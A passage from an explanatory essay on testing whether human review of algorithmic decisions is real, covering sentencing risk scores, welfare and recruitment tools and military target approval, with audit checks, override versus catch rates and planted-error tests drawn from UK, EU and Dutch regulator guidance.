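He would put the burden on the institution instead. Before adopting a tool, an agency would have to justify using any algorithm for that decision and produce evidence that the planned human review works. The public could then examine the case for the tool, and the agency would need democratic approval to use it.

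Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign that judges rely too heavily on risk scores, and they think this should calm fears of automation bias in the courts. However, most of their evidence comes from a few tools in American courts, and Green's argument does not depend on judges deferring to the tool. A judge who overrides a recommendation because of the defendant's race influences the outcome without correcting the tool's errors.

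Some human review has been shown to work. The officers who checked EU air passenger matches rejected most of them as false positives. In Dane County, following the tool without a judge would probably have led to more unnecessary bail. These examples count against a general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms. They are compatible with Green's demand for evidence, since in both cases somebody had measured the reviewers' work.

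The cadets' results and the Pakistani experiment suggest that training may help too. Only the Pakistani researchers assigned training at random, though, and West Point students differ from other young people in many ways besides their courses. Kahn and colleagues also cite research suggesting that the best defence against automation bias is a design that makes people check the output for themselves. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust.

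### Deciding before seeing the output

One such design reveals the machine's recommendation only after the reviewer has recorded a decision. A judge could enter a provisional sentence before opening the risk score, and would have to explain any later change. The court would then have a record of what changed after the judge saw the score, whereas in *Loomis* the main evidence of the score's effect was the judge's own account.

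The simulated criminal cases support this approach, since wrong advice did less harm when people answered before seeing it. Horowitz and Kahn's participants also answered first, which may be one reason so few cadets followed the AI's wrong advice. People who see the recommendation first might do worse on the same task.

Deciding before seeing the tool's recommendation takes longer, because the reviewer has to work through every case without the tool, and an agency that bought it to save time may not accept that. People also tend to defend an answer once they have given it, so they may reject good advice along with bad. The provisional decision can become a formality if officials learn to enter something quickly in order to see the score.

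The design is hardest to apply when software chooses which cases a person sees. A judge would have sentenced the defendant with or without a risk score, but an officer may never have heard of a man until the system proposed him as a target. The officer can infer the software's conclusion from the nomination alone. An army could hide the score and mix in names that the software had rated as harmless, so that officers would have to read the intelligence to distinguish them from the proposed targets.

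## Testing whether a human role is real

Reviewers may approve whatever the software proposes, even if their organisation trains them and hides the score until they have decided. Most of the evidence an auditor, court or defence lawyer needs to check for this is in ordinary records.

*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), published by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, sets out criteria for meaningful human involvement in automated decision-making (ADM). As under the EU guidelines on Article 22, reviewers need authority and competence and must consider the relevant data. They must do so for every decision, so spot checks are not enough.

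The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which examines why human review fails, and then *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation text, covers Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive as well as Article 22 of the GDPR. The Dutch authority published its final guidance in July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

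These documents don't bind a criminal court. The UK guidance was still a draft in August 2026, though courts will have to take account of the statutory code due to follow, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The draft doesn't cover police work, as the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) explains, but the British law enforcement rules in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) use the same test. The EDPS offers its checklist for self-assessment, not as a test of compliance. Nobody wrote this guidance for armies, but its questions about authority, information and time also make sense for an officer who approves targets.

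### What to ask for

| Check | Document or log | Sign of nominal review | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the outcome becomes fixed | Timestamps for the output, the review and the decision | The decision took effect before anyone opened the case | Someone assessed the case earlier, outside the system |
| Authority | Job description, targets, staff appraisals | Managers discourage changes or punish them | The same controls apply to approvals |
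| Information | The reviewer's screen and access rights | The reviewer sees only a name and a score | The reviewer learned the rest at a hearing or from a paper file |
| Competence | Training material and test results | The reviewer cannot explain what would change the output | A colleague with technical knowledge took part |
| Time | File access logs, caseloads, quotas | Approval came faster than anyone could read the file | The reviewer had read it before |
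| Forming a view first | Provisional decisions and their timestamps | The reviewer records a view only after seeing the output, and it always matches | The system shows everything at once, and the reviewer still works through the file |
| Results | Override log, re-examined cases, tests with planted errors | Reviewers miss most wrong recommendations | The errors were too subtle for any reviewer to find |
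| Reasons | Written reasons and their drafts | The reasons repeat the score or use identical wording | The cases were alike, or the office requires a template |

The records near the top of the table are usually the easiest to obtain, and the timestamps alone may settle whether the human role was real. Measuring results takes many cases, so a lawyer with one client can seldom do it. An auditor can, but a pattern across a thousand cases does not prove what happened in any one of them.

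### Where the outcome becomes fixed

The auditor should draw up a timeline for each case, showing when the software produced its output, when a person first opened the file, and when the decision took effect. In the ICO's view, human involvement counts only if it comes before the organisation applies the decision, and designing the system or entering the data does not count. If a refusal letter went out before anyone opened the file, the decision was solely automated.

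Sometimes a person acts in time but no longer reviews the case properly. When the ICO examined recruitment software, most employers said it only supported their managers' decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a tool that marked candidates red, amber or green. Managers studied the green candidates but only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classed the red rejections as solely automated, even though a manager had clicked the button each time.

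Each check therefore has to cover each kind of outcome separately. A court might examine low-risk defendants carefully before releasing them but approve detention for everyone in the highest risk band without real review. Average review times and override rates for the whole court could still look acceptable.

### Authority, information and competence

Targets, appraisals and internal messages are better evidence of whether reviewers are free to disagree with the system than their job descriptions, which will almost always say that they are. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, and advisers could change the result. The EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. According to the Dutch Data Protection Authority, one adviser recalled a trainer warning that the ministry would check any corrections and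 that staff would have to explain themselves.

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared tax and welfare records and issued demands for repayment. Staff were formally responsible for checking the demands, but many processed them without proper review because their targets rewarded volume. An auditor would not have found this problem by reading only their job descriptions. A useful test is to ask for the names of people who have overruled the system and find out what happened to them.

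To check what information reviewers have, the auditor can sit at a reviewer's desk and work through a closed case. The ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, guidance that predates the current British statute, warns that a review may not be meaningful if the reviewer can use only the data the system used. The Dutch regulator gives the example of a misplaced comma that makes a payment look large enough to suggest fraud. A person would recognise the typing error, but only if the screen shows the payment as well as the fraud warning.

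The same ICO guidance suggests testing a reviewer's competence by whether they can predict how the output would change with different inputs, identify the inputs that mattered most, and recognise when the output might be wrong. An auditor can ask a reviewer to do this for a closed case and compare the answers with what the tool does. If the reviewer fails but has a colleague who understands the software, the auditor should look for evidence that the two consulted each other on real cases.

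### Time, and who forms a view first

A reviewer who reads 250 words a minute needs 48 minutes to read a 12,000-word case file. If the log records an approval four minutes after the reviewer opened the file, the reviewer had time to read about 1,000 words, or a twelfth of it.

That approval needs explaining, but it does not prove that the review was nominal. The reviewer may have read the file the day before, or have known most of it from an earlier hearing. The file's access log will help to check this, because the approval screen's log may cover only the last step. The Dutch Data Protection Authority says there is no ideal review time, since it depends on the decision. A long recorded review time also proves little, because a file can stay open while the reviewer is away.

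Workloads can reveal a problem even without individual logs. A reviewer who must clear 40 such files in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. A reviewer cannot do 48 minutes of reading in that time, so the organisation has to show that the files need less reading or that someone else does part of it. The EDPS recommends setting a maximum workload for each shift.

If reviewers record a provisional decision before they see the output, the auditor can count how often they changed it afterwards and in which direction. Where these records don't exist, the Dutch regulator suggests asking reviewers to decide several cases without the algorithm's input, then comparing their decisions with the algorithm's. Close agreement would be a good innocent explanation for a low override rate. If reviewers often disagree with the tool when they can't see its output but almost never when they can, they are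 probably deferring to it.

### Override rates and catch rates

The override rate is the easiest result to measure but also the easiest to misread. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, each with two possible outcomes, and 100 are wrong. Two reviewers, Adams and Baker, each check all 1,000.

| | Adams | Baker |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations changed | 10 | 70 |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 1 | 60 |
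| Correct recommendations spoiled | 9 | 10 |
| Override rate | 10 ÷ 1,000 = 1% | 70 ÷ 1,000 = 7% |
| Catch rate | 1 ÷ 100 = 1% | 60 ÷ 100 = 60% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 100 − 1 + 9 = 108 | 100 − 60 + 10 = 50 |

Baker halves the number of wrong decisions, whereas Adams increases it. Ten recommendations picked at random would, on average, have included one of the wrong ones, so Adams did no better than chance.

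Now suppose the tool is much better, only ten of its recommendations are wrong, and Adams changes exactly those ten. The override rate is still 1%, but the catch rate is 100%. The override rate alone therefore cannot distinguish a perfect reviewer from a useless one, so the Dutch regulator treats the number of rejections as a starting point for investigation. The ICO warns that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers both routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they assessed its output.

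A high override rate does not show that the system as a whole works well. Even after Baker's work, 50 people receive the wrong decision. The EDPS considers that a system needing frequent intervention to avoid harm is badly designed, and that nobody should deploy it until its makers have fixed it.

The wrong recommendations are known in the example, but a real auditor has to identify them by having experts re-examine closed cases, including those where the reviewer accepted the recommendation. The EDPS gives 10% as an example sampling rate and advises including cases with different kinds of outcome.

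A 10% sample of Baker's 930 acceptances is 93 files, about four of which would contain an error that Baker missed. Given chance variation, that result is compatible with about 16 to 98 missed errors among all 930. If the experts also confirm Baker's 60 corrections, the catch rate could be roughly 38% to 79%. This would be enough to rule out rubber-stamping, but not to show whether the review was good or mediocre.

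### Planting errors

A planted-error test avoids this problem because the auditor knows in advance which recommendations are wrong. The Dutch regulator and *Human review*, part of the ICO's audit toolkit, both suggest a version called "mystery shopping", in which someone deliberately gives reviewers misleading information.

Suppose auditors attach a wrong recommendation to 60 of 300 closed files, and reviewers catch six of the errors, or 10%. The 95% Wilson interval, a range of true catch rates that would fit this result reasonably well, runs from about 5% to 20%. Even at the top of that range, the reviewers would miss about four errors in five. If the auditors had planted only ten errors and reviewers had caught one, the catch rate would also be 10%, but the interval would run from about 2% to 40%.

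The 240 sound recommendations are just as necessary, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 60 errors and still be useless. If reviewers reject six of the 60 wrong recommendations and 24 of the 240 sound ones, they reject 10% of each and evidently cannot tell them apart.

The interval accounts for chance, but not for planted errors that differ from the tool's real ones. An obvious error, such as a birth date in the future, makes the reviewers look better than they are, and one that no expert could find in the file makes them look worse. The fairest source of planted errors is a list of mistakes the tool has actually made. The test also takes a lot of time. At 48 minutes a file, 300 files take 240 hours, or three working days for each of ten reviewers. Each reviewer would see about six planted errors, so the result would measure the team's performance but give little information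 about any one member.

Auditors must run this test on closed or simulated cases, never on live sentences or strikes. The test exists because reviewers may miss errors, and in a live case any they missed would take effect. At a catch rate of 10%, 54 of the 60 false recommendations would go through, and people would go to prison or die because of the audit. Planning to intercept the errors later would not make a live test safe, because that relies on another human check that nobody has tested. The EDPS limits planted anomalies to occasions when they will not affect individuals.

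Airport security is a rare setting where live testing is safe. Software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they found or missed them. Missing a fictional threat endangers nobody, but a test that used a false recommendation about a real defendant could not be made harmless in this way.

### The recorded reasons

In its toolkit, the ICO asks organisations to log each override and the reasons for it. An auditor should also ask for reviewers' reasons for accepting the system's recommendations. If reviewers must explain only their disagreements, agreeing is less work, and the log will contain nothing about the cases where nominal review is most likely.

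Good reasons mention a fact that was not in the software's output and that the auditor can check in the file. A sentence such as "I have considered all the circumstances" could accompany any decision. The auditor can test whether reasons are specific to their cases by removing the names and scores from ten sets and asking a colleague to match them to the ten files. Failure suggests that the reasons have little to do with the individual cases, though it may also mean that the cases were very similar.

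If a language model may have drafted the reasons for a decision, their detail is no longer fair evidence that the decision-maker read the file, so the auditor also needs the draft history and the prompts.

Missing records should generally count against the organisation, as they did against Uber. According to a policy response from the Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, one of the data protection regulator's concerns about its automated selection of cases was that meaningful human intervention did not always follow, or that the tax authority could not yet demonstrate it. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS says the organisation should presume that the system decides alone and apply effective oversight accordingly.

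### A sentencing tool

A defence lawyer who suspects that a judge simply followed a risk assessment tool can usually obtain the pre-sentence report, the transcript and the written reasons. These records show whether the score was in the file before the judge heard the defence, whether the judge answered any challenge to it, and whether the reasons mention facts that point the other way. If the lawyer proved that the tool had counted someone else's conviction and the judge still repeated the original score, that would be strong evidence that the review was nominal. If the judge never mentions the score, the judge may have ignored it or followed it without saying so.

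The lawyer will not get a log of what the judge read in private. Data protection authorities cannot demand one either, because they are not allowed to supervise courts' judicial work. Only the judiciary, or researchers whom judges have agreed to help, could therefore audit many cases.

Criminal sentencing has no agreed right answers. Two careful judges may give the same burglar 18 months and 30 months, and neither is wrong in the way that a misread number is wrong. Auditors therefore cannot calculate a catch rate for sentences. The EDPS recommends that reviewers of such decisions at least receive criteria for what counts as a good one. Auditors could then compare the reasons given for a sentence with those criteria.

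Facts in the file have right answers, so auditors can test whether judges check them. They can take closed cases and plant errors that change the score: another man's conviction, an offence counted twice, or a wrong age. Judges who catch these errors have read the file, but they may still give too much weight to a correctly calculated score.

Auditors can measure that weight by changing the risk score and keeping the rest of the file the same. For example, they might give 40 judges the same closed burglary case, showing 20 of them a score of two out of ten and the other 20 a score of nine. If the average sentence were 18 months with the low score and 30 months with the high one, the score would probably account for most of the 12-month gap. In Wisconsin, where judges may not use the score to set the severity of a sentence, that result would suggest that some were doing so anyway.

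If judges changed their sentences when only the score changed, they could be giving the score too much weight while still weighing other things, so this result alone would not show that their role was nominal. Auditors would also have to vary the file while keeping the score constant, perhaps by adding strong evidence that the defendant had stopped using drugs. If the sentences changed with the score but never with the file, the judges would be adding nothing. Volunteers who know they are taking part in an exercise may read more carefully than they do on a busy workday, so a good result is weaker evidence than a bad one.

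### A target-approval cell

Only someone with a security clearance and the power to demand documents, such as a military inspector or a parliamentary committee, could carry out these checks on an army. Investigators should begin with the orders and settings that apply before any officer sees a name. They should establish who set the threshold, when it changed, and whether anyone told staff to adopt the resulting list. If officers have written orders to approve every man on the list without reading the intelligence, the review is nominal by design.

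For individual targets, the inspector needs a copy of what the officer saw, including the dates of the images, and a log of the intelligence reports the officer opened. An approval after 20 seconds has an innocent explanation if an analyst had spent weeks on the target and the officer had followed that work, which the analyst's file should confirm. If a missile launcher was about to fire, 20 seconds may have been all the time there was. Neither explanation works well for hundreds of men approved as targets at the same speed while they were at home.

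Armies may point out that two people approve each target. The EDPS mentions weapon systems among the areas where a second reviewer can make oversight more reliable. It distinguishes a reviewer who checks a colleague's decision from one who judges the case without knowing that decision. Suppose each of two officers catches 60% of wrong targets. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of wrong targets, so together they catch 84%. If both look at the same outdated satellite image, they will tend to miss the same wrong targets, and the combined rate may stay close to 60%. The inspector should find out whether the second officer had separate information and whether that officer could see that a colleague had already approved the target.

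Testers can plant errors in targeting systems too, using a copy with no connection to the live target list. An exercise might include a fighter's phone that now belongs to his brother, or a former barracks that is now a school. Officers who miss these errors under calm conditions are unlikely to do better during a war.

Real strikes are a much poorer source of results. An army often cannot establish afterwards who a dead man was, and it may never learn whether the people its officers rejected as targets were fighters. Investigators concentrate on strikes that caused an outcry, which are not a representative sample. An inspector therefore cannot calculate a catch rate from real strikes. Because the logs are secret, outsiders, including relatives of the dead, would have to trust the inspector's conclusion without seeing the evidence behind it.

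### Reviewers who know they are being measured

Measuring reviewers changes how they behave. The Dutch Data Protection Authority warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm, as probably happened in the Polish job centres. Reviewers can also learn to produce good figures. They can leave each file open for 48 minutes if short reviews attract attention, or change a few unimportant recommendations if a low override rate looks bad.

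Suppose Adams hears that Baker's 7% override rate impressed the auditors, and changes 70 of the original 1,000 recommendations at random. On average, seven of those recommendations will have been wrong and 63 correct, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 100 to 100 − 7 + 63 = 156, even though Adams now has the same override rate as Baker. In sentencing, a change can also be trivial, such as 35 months where the software recommended 36, so auditors should record the size of each change as well as the number of changes.

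Tests with planted errors are harder to game, but reviewers will start to recognise the errors if auditors keep using the same kind. Managers can also do harm by turning a measure into a target. A minimum override rate, for instance, would force reviewers of a very accurate tool to override correct recommendations. Logs from before the audit was announced are likely to be the most trustworthy. If review times triple in the week the auditors arrive, the shorter times before then need explaining.
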